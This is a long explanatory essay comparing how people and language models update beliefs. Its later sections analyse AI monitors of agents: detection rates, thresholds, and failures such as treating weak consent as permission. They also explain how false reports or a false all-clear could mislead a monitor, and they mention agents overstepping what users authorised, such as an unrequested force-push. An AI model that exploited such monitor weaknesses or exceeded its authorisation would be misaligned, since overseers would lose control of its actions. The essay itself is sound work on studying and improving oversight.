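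People's final probabilities often agreed with their own estimates of how likely each sample was, which supported the view that they misjudged the evidence. Edwards objected that these estimates concerned whole samples, so people had already had to combine several chips to make them. The evidence that people combined information poorly was stronger. When people judged items of evidence one at a time and the experimenters combined those judgements by Bayes' rule, the results were better than people's own conclusions, both in the laboratory and in simulated military intelligence and medical diagnosis.

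Neither explanation accounts for the finding that people revise almost correctly after the first item in a sequence. Du Charme showed people numbers drawn from one of two bell curves and asked them to state the odds on each curve. They revised correctly while the odds lay between 10 to 1 against and 10 to 1 in favour, but revised too little beyond that range. When Du Charme set different prior odds, the range moved to centre on them, so a fixed dislike of numbers like 99% can't fully explain the result. This result doesn't explain the bag task either, since someone accurate up to 10 to 1 would have answered at least 91%.

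*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) proposes a later explanation that doesn't assume any bias. People estimate probabilities by recalling cases, and they misread some of them at random. Suppose 97 of 100 remembered cases are of one kind and a person misreads one case in ten. They will count about 88 of that kind. When the true figure is 50%, the errors cancel out on average. Random errors therefore pull estimates toward the middle, and *Surprisingly Rational* shows this pattern in many experiments.

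### People over-react too

The early experiments mostly used strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point to a survey that lists over 500 sets of experimental conditions. In none of them was a signal right less than 60% of the time. They gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths, each starting from even odds, and found that people over-reacted to signals below 60% and under-reacted to those above about 67%. People treated the very weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. The results fit a formula:

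perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A signal that is right 51% of the time moves such a person to 52%, and one that is right 95% of the time moves them only to 88%. The two errors meet at 64%. In the payment example, the failed-write line would take this person from 20% to 63% instead of 80%.

But the formula can't reproduce the 70% to 80% that people answer in the bag task. It gives 96% when applied to each chip separately and 90% when applied to the whole sample. People must also underweight the number of chips, and Augenblick and colleagues found this when they varied how many signals people received. This again suggests that people combine evidence poorly, although the formula comes from different people in a different decade.

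Griffin and Tversky had offered a related explanation in 1992. They distinguished the strength of evidence, which is how lopsided a sample is, from its weight, which is how credible the sample's size makes it (not the same as "weight of evidence"). Four red chips in four draws, eight in twelve and 52 in a hundred all leave a surplus of four red chips, so all three justify the same confidence, 97%. People pay too much attention to the proportion of red and too little to the number of draws, so they are far more confident after four out of four than after 52 out of a hundred.

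Massey and Wu extended the idea in 2005 to sources that can change. Their participants watched coloured balls and judged whether the source had switched to a different mix. People reacted mainly to the balls and too little to how noisy the signals were or how often switches happened. If a switch has a prior probability of 2% and a ball favours it by a factor of 1.5, the updated probability should be 3%. If the prior is 20% and the factor is 9, it should be 69%. Someone who reacts similarly in both cases over-reacts in the first, where the source is stable and the signal noisy, and under-reacts in the second, where the source is unstable and the signal clear.

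People can also over-react to strong evidence if they neglect the prior. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) treats this neglect and conservatism as the two general forms of updating error, with opposite effects on the size of a revision. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the guesses of 221 Californian students about which of two bingo cages some balls came from. It estimates that about half of the students gave the sample too much weight relative to the prior, 29% gave it too little, and 21% balanced the two but answered erratically.

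*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026), the most recent urn experiment, also found over-reaction to informative signals. People judged which of two suspects was a thief, or which of two urns some balls came from. The main result concerns clues that, like a placebo event, were equally likely whichever answer was true. People should have ignored these clues, but they often reset their estimate to exactly 50%, however much evidence they had already seen. A rule that included such resets best described 37% of participants in the detective story and 22% in the urn task. The figure fell to 9% when the empty clues were replaced by a message stating that there was no new information.

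"People are conservative" is too simple a standard for comparison, partly because psychologists' conclusions have depended on how they ran their experiments. A 1967 review of more than 160 experiments concluded that probability theory was a good basis for describing human judgement, but within seven years the field had turned to systematic errors. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, link this shift to the use of written scenarios in place of tasks in which people learned from experience.

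### Anchoring on a number

In the best-known anchoring experiment, from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. The 20-point gap between the answers was 36% of the 55-point gap between the irrelevant numbers on the wheel.

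The closest result for a model is almost the same size. In the intensive-care study, Qwen3-8B's new estimates moved by about a third as much as the invented earlier estimates it was given. But people could see that the wheel had nothing to do with Africa, whereas the model couldn't tell that the earlier estimate was invented. The size of the effect also depends on which numbers the experimenter chooses, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

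People similarly carry over earlier estimates from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work with a simulated AI system whose accuracy differed across three tasks: grammar, travel planning and questions about images. When a person's estimate of the system's accuracy at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Some of this carryover may be reasonable, since a system that is good at one task is often good at another.

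### The same urns for models

Mu and colleagues gave the bingo-cage tasks to three generations of OpenAI's models, with nearly the same instructions that people had received. They scored efficiency, which is the chance of picking the right cage as a percentage of the best possible chance. Participants chose a cage in one task and stated a probability in the other, from which the researchers inferred the choice.

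| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a cage | 84.9% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| State a probability | 75.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 96.0% |

People can revise their beliefs too conservatively and still score well on efficiency, because a person who says 75% when the answer is 97% still picks the right cage. Among the people who stated probabilities, the conservative ones were more efficient than those who were right on average but erratic. The stated probabilities show conservatism more directly. GPT-4o's median answers almost coincided with Bayes' rule over the whole range, while more than half of the people revised conservatively.

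The written reasoning shows that GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior, as many people do, while GPT-4 usually identified Bayes' rule as the right method but made mistakes in the algebra. GPT-4 gave too much weight to the prior when it chose a cage and to the sample when it stated a probability, so it had no consistent human-like bias. GPT-4o mostly did the calculation correctly, and o1 was nearly perfect in a limited test. People had to rely on intuition, so the comparison is more between human intuition and model arithmetic than between two ways of judging evidence.

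Agreement with Bayes' rule can also be nearly automatic. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated studies in which people judge a man or a woman from the same evidence, and compared each final judgement with the one implied by the judge's own prior and likelihoods. The two were close for both people and models, though the differences were statistically significant. But in one of these studies, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, because the model assigned the evidence zero probability under the alternative. Bayes' rule then gives 100% whatever the prior, so the comparison hardly tests how a model weighs a prior against evidence.

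### Learning from outcomes

Models and people differ more clearly when they learn from a series of outcomes. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) had 110 people, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two options a hundred times. After each choice, they saw the outcomes of both options. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the risky one gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, an average loss of 0.1 points per choice.

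People took the risky option 71% of the time and the models took it 74% to 90% of the time, as if they all gave the rare loss too little weight. Despite these similar totals, their choices just after a loss were quite different. The surprise of a loss made people more likely to switch, whichever option they had just chosen. Those who had just taken the risky option switched away from it 33% of the time after a 10-point loss, compared with 22% after a gain. Those who had just played safe moved to the risky option 58% of the time after seeing it lose, compared with 48% after seeing it win.

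The models showed no such effect. They avoided the risky option immediately after a loss but, one round later, mostly chose as if the loss had never happened. A rule of picking whichever option did better in the last round matched 67% of people's choices and 78% to 91% of the models', depending on the model and format. The rounds were independent, so the latest outcome deserved no more weight than any earlier one. Repeating the full history in every prompt didn't remove the models' reliance on the last round. Horowitz and Plonsky suspect that people were looking for patterns in the outcomes, and that training to predict the next word makes a model favour recent text. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out an average.

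An event study that took only one reading of the models, straight after the loss, would miss how quickly its effect faded.

### When the rule changes

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a player matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which attribute counts. After eight correct answers in a row, the rule changes without warning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave 64 rounds of the task to 120 people and five models. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched more cards correctly than people, and a model fitted to the choices suggested that these four responded more strongly to feedback. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people.

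The four better models made mostly perseverative errors, which means they applied the old rule after it had changed. People and DeepSeek-R1 made more errors of other kinds. Near-perfect play also produces a high share of perseverative errors, so the four models weren't necessarily stubborn. Even a perfect player makes one after every rule change, because the only sign of the change is that the old rule fails. The player then has two attributes left to try and picks the wrong one half the time. If each attribute matches a different card, six changes produce six perseverative errors and about four others, counting the search for the first rule. Good players also reach more changes, which adds to their unavoidable perseverative errors. A test for stubbornness should therefore count only the perseverative errors made after the first failure following each change.

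The models also had an advantage, because their prompts listed all their earlier choices and results, which people had to remember. The task covers only one of the situations that Massey and Wu studied. Its feedback is always accurate and its rule changes often, conditions under which people tend to react too little. It doesn't show whether models would over-react to noisy feedback from a rule that almost never changes.

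### Equal scores by different routes

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) examined separately how people and models search for evidence and how they interpret it. In its game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with certain buttons blocked in some rounds, and then names the biased one. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini.

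Models with extended reasoning interpreted evidence better than people but were worse at choosing what evidence to collect. These two sources of error can be separated by calculating how well a perfect reasoner would have done with the evidence each player collected. People lost 1.5 percentage points by pressing the wrong buttons and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion, while the models lost 5.1 and 2.9 points respectively.

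The researchers also fitted a memory parameter to each player's choices. A "stubborn" player gives most weight to early evidence, and a "forgetful" one to late evidence. Weak models were often very stubborn or very forgetful, and extended reasoning moved them toward weighting all the evidence equally. In one game, the evidence switched from favouring button C to favouring button A around the eleventh round. GPT-OSS-20B followed the switch at high reasoning effort but stayed with C at low effort. The same model can therefore look conservative or nearly Bayesian depending on how much it writes before answering, which is some evidence against a built-in, human-like bias.

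### A shared pattern is not a shared cause

Models could come to resemble people in at least three ways. One is by having read the classic problems. Textbooks print urn problems, such as those about bags of chips and bingo cages, together with their solutions. GPT-4 often recites Bayes' rule, which suggests that it recognised the exercise. That would explain why models do well on urn problems but poorly on drug experiments or news. Li, Zhang and colleagues reworded their instructions and changed the payoffs to make recognition harder. A stronger check is to present the same likelihood ratios as an urn problem and as a log file, because a model that is accurate only on the urn problem has learned that exercise rather than how to revise beliefs in general.

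Models may also copy human errors from the text they train on. Cheng and colleagues found that large models approximate Bayes' rule fairly well by default, with predictable deviations, and can imitate several biased rules when asked to. A model can therefore produce a human bias without sharing the limits on memory or attention that cause it in people. But even training a model on human choices doesn't guarantee that it will behave like people. Guiomar and colleagues tested Centaur, a family of models trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments, and found that it performed near chance on the button task and was far more forgetful than people. The models that followed the latest outcome didn't match people closely either, because they didn't switch after surprises as people do.

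The remaining possibility is that a model's errors come from how it re-reads its context. This fits both the preference for the latest outcome and the coin experiments, in which writing out the counts largely eliminated the errors. It doesn't explain why Gemma 3 held on to a visible answer only when the answer was labelled as its own. That looks more like a person defending a choice, and the model could have learned it from human writing.

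To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give people and models the same written record of outcomes and move one surprising loss from the end to the middle. The loss should count equally as evidence in either place. If the position changes the models' choices but not people's, the models' error comes from how they read the record. If people also combine evidence better when they can look back at the record, part of what psychologists called conservatism was a failure of memory.

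| Human effect | Closest model result | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatism in urn tasks | GPT-4o's median answers nearly followed Bayes' rule | No |
| Neglect of the prior | GPT-3.5 often ignored it; GPT-4o gave it about the right weight | Only in the older model |
| Anchoring on an arbitrary number | An invented earlier estimate moved Qwen3-8B by a third of the change | Similar size, but the number could have been informative |
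| Too little attention to sample size | Models misjudged what 64 coin tosses were worth, in both directions | Partly |
| Over-reaction to weak signals | Every model over-reacted to the mostly weak results in EDB-Bio | Yes |
| Under-reaction to strong signals | GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly too far after strong checks | No |
| Neglect of how noisy or changeable a source is | Four of five models beat people when the rule changed, with perfectly accurate feedback | Unknown for noisy feedback |
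| Resetting to 50% after an empty clue | Balanced articles raised small models' low forecasts by 3 to 7 points | Unclear, since a partial pull toward 50% would look the same |
| Too little weight on rare events | GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash made similar choices overall | In the totals, but not round by round |
| Switching after a surprise | The same two models followed the latest outcome | No |
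| Good search, weaker conclusions | Reasoning models searched worse and concluded better | No, the reverse |

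## What do these errors mean for models that watch over fast-moving events?

A model that monitors fast-moving events reads a stream of logs, incident reports or another agent's actions and decides, as each item arrives, whether someone should step in. It will raise the alarm late if it gives new evidence too little weight, while too much weight leads to false alarms, which waste people's time and may make them ignore real ones.

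### How companies use monitors

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that people who see many of them stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, and blocks any action that looks dangerous or goes beyond what the user authorised. Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, says the reason for the change is that human approval of every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

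OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor the company built for agents that work for hours or days. The monitor reads an agent's whole history, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can lead to an outcome the user would not approve. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue.

OpenAI also monitors the models it is still developing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and wrote. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it extended this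 kind of monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says takes significant compute.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The alert target doesn't include the time the system takes to flag the activity. An event study would include it by measuring from when the first evidence arrives.

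### When does the alarm come?

Suppose a monitor initially assigns a 1% probability to an agent damaging a database, and raises an alarm at 90%. Each step brings 6 decibans of evidence of damage. In decibans, 1% is −20 and 90% is +9.5, so the monitor needs 29.5 decibans, or just under five steps of evidence, to raise the alarm. The table shows the probability it assigns if it gives the evidence the correct weight, half that weight, or one and a half times that weight.

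| Step | Correct weight | Half weight | One and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 14% | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 39% | 7% | 84% |
| 4 | 72% | 14% | **98%** |
| 5 | **91%** | 24% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 99.99% | **91%** | over 99.99% |

The correct monitor raises the alarm at step 5, the half-weight monitor at step 10 and the over-reacting monitor at step 4. If the agent deletes one table at each step, it deletes five more tables before the half-weight monitor's alarm than before the correct monitor's, and one fewer before the over-reacting monitor's.

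The over-reacting monitor gains that one step, but its alarms are less reliable. When its stated belief is exactly 90%, it has added 29.5 decibans, but the evidence warrants only two-thirds of that, or 19.7, which gives a belief of about 48%. In this stream, the warranted belief at the alarm is 72%, because the monitor jumps from 84% to 98%. If the evidence came in smaller pieces, the monitor would raise the alarm at close to 90%, and about half of its alarms would be false.

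The statistician Abraham Wald developed the theory of such decisions in the 1940s. In sequential testing, an inspector adds up the weight of evidence after each observation and stops as soon as the total reaches an upper or a lower limit, instead of fixing the number of observations in advance. The monitor here has only an upper limit. Two approximate rules describe what that limit costs and what it buys:

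average steps to a real alarm ≈ decibans needed / average decibans per step

chance of a false alarm in a harmless session ≤ 1 / likelihood ratio needed

Going from 1% to 90% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 891. The half-weight monitor reaches 90% only when the ratio is 891 squared, while the over-reacting monitor gets there at 891 to the power of two-thirds, or about 93. Suppose each monitor watches 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and eventually raises an alarm in all 100.

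| Weight given to evidence | Likelihood ratio at the alarm | Step of the alarm | False alarms, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 794,000 | 10 | Almost none |
| Correct | 891 | 5 | 11 |
| One and a half times | 93 | 4 | 107 |

With 100 real alarms and 107 false ones, 48% of the over-reacting monitor's alarms are real, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

A monitor that always gives evidence half its weight therefore behaves like a correct monitor with a much stricter threshold, and its operators can correct it by lowering the threshold. A monitor that gives evidence its full weight but takes three steps to absorb it is harder to correct this way. It raises the alarm at step 8 instead of step 5. To get the alarm at step 5, its operators would have to lower the threshold to 14%, the belief warranted by only two steps of evidence, and about six in seven alarms could then be false.

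That might still be acceptable if a false alarm only pauses a session for a few minutes. A 90% threshold suits alarms that trigger disruptive actions, such as shutting down a payment system. At a threshold of 20%, the correct monitor would raise the alarm at step 3 and the half-weight monitor at step 5, so under-reaction would delay the alarm by two steps instead of five. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause the activity unless they can show the alert is false similarly allows action at a lower level of suspicion.

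### What tests of monitors have found

Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code makes this trade-off in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. On its own, it blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. The second stage reasons about the actions the first stage flagged. With both stages, the monitor blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary actions but missed 17% of those that had gone too far.

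Expressed in decibans, these rates mean that a block by the first stage alone adds about 10 decibans of evidence that an action is dangerous, and a block by both stages adds 23. A pass subtracts 11 decibans when the first stage is used alone, but only 8 with the full system. Reasoning therefore made a block stronger evidence of danger but a pass weaker evidence of safety. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses among 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

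In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but treated a weak sign of consent as permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). That request doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the code's stored history. This is over-reaction to weak evidence, like the almond milk example in the story about Noor.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as monitors of programming agents. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each. In one, the monitor must find behaviour that the written requirements left open. In another, it must find five places where the code departs from its documentation even though all existing tests pass. The third uses records of real sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor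 must identify that decision and cite the evidence for it.

On the real sessions, the models cited at least one of the correct pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of the records (median about 9,500 tokens) to 42% in the longest third (median about 86,000 tokens). Long sessions may also be more complicated, so length may not explain the whole drop.

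All of these examples contained something to find. To test for false alarms, Sun and colleagues separately mixed 50 sessions that warranted an alert with 50 that didn't. They also tried a graph of the agent's behaviour, built by fixed rules, that groups related actions and links each to its source. The table gives each model's alert rate for sessions that warranted an alert, then for those that didn't, and the weight of evidence an alert provides.

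| Monitor | Raw record | Decibans | With graph | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% / 88% | 0.1 | 94% / 84% | 0.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 50% / 40% | 1.0 | 58% / 30% | 2.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% / 36% | 1.1 | 54% / 16% | 5.3 |

Luna raised an alert in nine out of ten sessions that warranted one, but it did so nearly as often in the other sessions, so its alerts were almost worthless as evidence. GLM-5.3 with the graph missed almost half of the sessions that warranted an alert, but its alerts were much stronger evidence that something needed attention. These estimates are rough because there were only 50 sessions of each kind. The sessions also tested alerts about decisions that a user would want to check, which are usually less clear-cut than an attack or an outage.

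AgentMonBench gives the monitor the whole record at once, so it measures whether a model finds the problem but not how soon. Annotators have already marked the evidence for each decision in the real sessions, so an experimenter could measure speed by revealing the record one step at a time and counting the steps between that evidence and the first alert.

### The corrupted sensor

In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran used a conventional statistical program to track electricity demand in Germany and adjust generation, and had a language model explain each adjustment to a human operator. For ten hourly steps, they added 600 megawatts to every demand reading. The program's estimate drifted upward by as much as 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini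 model each wrote ten explanations, and none of the 30 mentioned anything suspicious. At the tenth step, GPT-4o described the program's response as routine.

Raval and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the models were unable to notice the error. They tried only one size of error, about one and a half times the program's normal error of 403 megawatts. Their prompt told the models to focus on practical implications, "not the math". Each explanation covered a single step, with no record of earlier steps. They also didn't compare the models with a simple statistical detector, so they couldn't tell whether the error was large enough to catch. All three models are also older ones.

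An explainer that sees one step at a time can't add up evidence across readings, however well it weighs each one. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a detector compares each reading with an independent forecast whose errors follow a bell curve and average 403 megawatts in size. A reading 600 megawatts too high then provides about 3 decibans of evidence for a fault of that size. This would raise a monitor's estimated probability of a fault only from 1% to 2%, so silence after any one reading could be correct. Ten such readings provide about 31 decibans, just enough to raise the probability from 1% to 90%, though the total would be smaller if forecast errors persist from one hour to the next.

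### What operators can do

The evidence for the most obvious remedies is uneven, and several of them rest on experiments that had nothing to do with monitoring.

| Measure | Basis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make a fresh assessment beside the running one | Inference from medical estimates and conversations | Rereading the record |
| Keep raw records beside summaries | Partly direct, from AgentMonBench; partly inference from coin tosses | Storage and longer inputs |
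| Plant test events with known answers | Direct for detection, inference for speed | Building realistic events |
| Set the threshold from the measured reaction | Inference from biological forecasts | New tests after every change |
| Send slow cases to a person | Current practice, with little published evidence of its benefit | Delay and fatigue |

A monitor that rereads its own earlier verdicts may stay close to them, as the intensive-care model did. Operators can compare its verdict with a fresh assessment made without the earlier ones, and a large gap between the two is a reason to look more closely. The fresh assessment still needs the old evidence, or it will miss the weak early clues, but rereading that evidence takes many more tokens. In a session of 100 steps with 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that keeps only a short note of its verdict reads about 100,000 tokens. Rereading everything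 at every step takes about 5 million, and doing so at every tenth step takes 550,000. Reusing stored computation can reduce the processing needed, as it does in the second stage of Anthropic's monitor, whose input is almost identical to the first stage's. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

Long sessions also force monitors to rely on summaries, and the coin experiments showed that models can give a summary far more or less weight than the record it replaces. A summary may also omit the crucial line. In many of the failed agent runs, no agent mentioned the contrary evidence, so a monitor that read only the agents' accounts would have missed it too. But adding more text can make a monitor worse. When Anthropic gave its monitor the agent's own messages and the results of its actions, the monitor performed worse on the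 dangerous actions. It is probably better to store the raw record where the monitor can look things up, and to link each summary to its sources. The graph tested by Sun and colleagues works roughly this way, and it raised the share of correctly cited evidence from 42% to 53% in the longest third of real sessions.

The monitor's question also matters. Raval and colleagues picked 20 steps for each model at which the program had made a poor choice, and asked the model why the program had made that choice. The models wrote a fluent justification 80% to 95% of the time, partly because the question asked for a reason. Asking whether the action was justified might work better, but the researchers did not test this.

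Operators can plant events to find out whether a monitor works before a real incident occurs. OpenAI replayed past sessions in which an agent had misbehaved, with its new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and reviewers judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Operators could also measure speed by running an event study on copies of the stream, using evidence of known weight. Invented events may be too easy to catch, though. Anthropic's monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data but 17% of the real overeager actions. These are different kinds of danger, so realism may not explain the whole gap.

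Operators who know a monitor's reaction share can adjust its alarm threshold to compensate. In the earlier example, if the half-weight monitor raised the alarm at a stated 23% and the over-reacting one at 99.6%, both would raise it at step 5, like the correct monitor. A comparable rescaling improved Claude Opus 5's forecasts in EDB-Bio, but that test did not involve alarms. The method also assumes a constant reaction share, which can change with the form of the evidence. A threshold that suits log lines could be wrong for written incident reports, so operators would need to measure the reaction share separately for each.

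If tests show that a monitor revises too slowly for the event it watches, a person can review cases before the monitor reaches its threshold, but the number of cases has to stay manageable. Claude Code stops and calls the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. If 0.4% of harmless actions trigger a block, independently of one another, 20 false blocks will accumulate after about 5,000 checked actions, so false alarms alone will stop a long enough session and call the user. A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may approve a harmful action out of habit. Pausing the agent before the review gives the reviewer more time but doesn't reduce the number of cases.

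### Is a slow monitor harder to mislead?

One clear advantage of slow revision is that it takes more false reports to set off the monitor. Suppose a broken sensor or a malicious user produces a series of false reports, each of which looks like 6 decibans of evidence. Four reports will set off the over-reacting monitor, five the correct one, and ten the half-weight one. Giving evidence half weight can even be correct, as it was for the failed-write line when the log collector was faulty.

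But the half-weight monitor is equally slow to react to true reports. Its operators could get the same resistance to false reports from a correctly weighted monitor by raising the threshold to 99.99%, and could lower it again for events where delay is more dangerous. They don't have that choice when the slowness comes from underweighting the evidence. A test should therefore plant both true and false reports.

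The argument for resistance is stronger when the false report is reassuring. If the correct monitor has reached 72% at step 4 and then receives a false all-clear apparently worth 12 decibans, it falls back to 14% and needs three more steps of evidence to raise the alarm, instead of one. Giving reassurance half weight would shorten the delay by one step but cause more false alarms when the reassurance is genuine. Claude Code's monitor already treats whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it, yet weak signs of approval still account for most of the misses that Anthropic examined. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to fix this, but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

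Operators could instead limit how much any one source can contribute. With a limit of 12 decibans per source, a single corrupted source could raise the monitor's suspicion from 1% to at most 14%. Three independent sources that each supplied 6 decibans per step would still set off the alarm at step 2. But an incident visible to only one source would never set it off, so such cases would need a human check. The software around the model should probably enforce the limit, since models often misjudged how reliable or independent their sources were in the experiments with news and invented reports. None of those experiments involved monitoring, so the case for such a limit is an inference.
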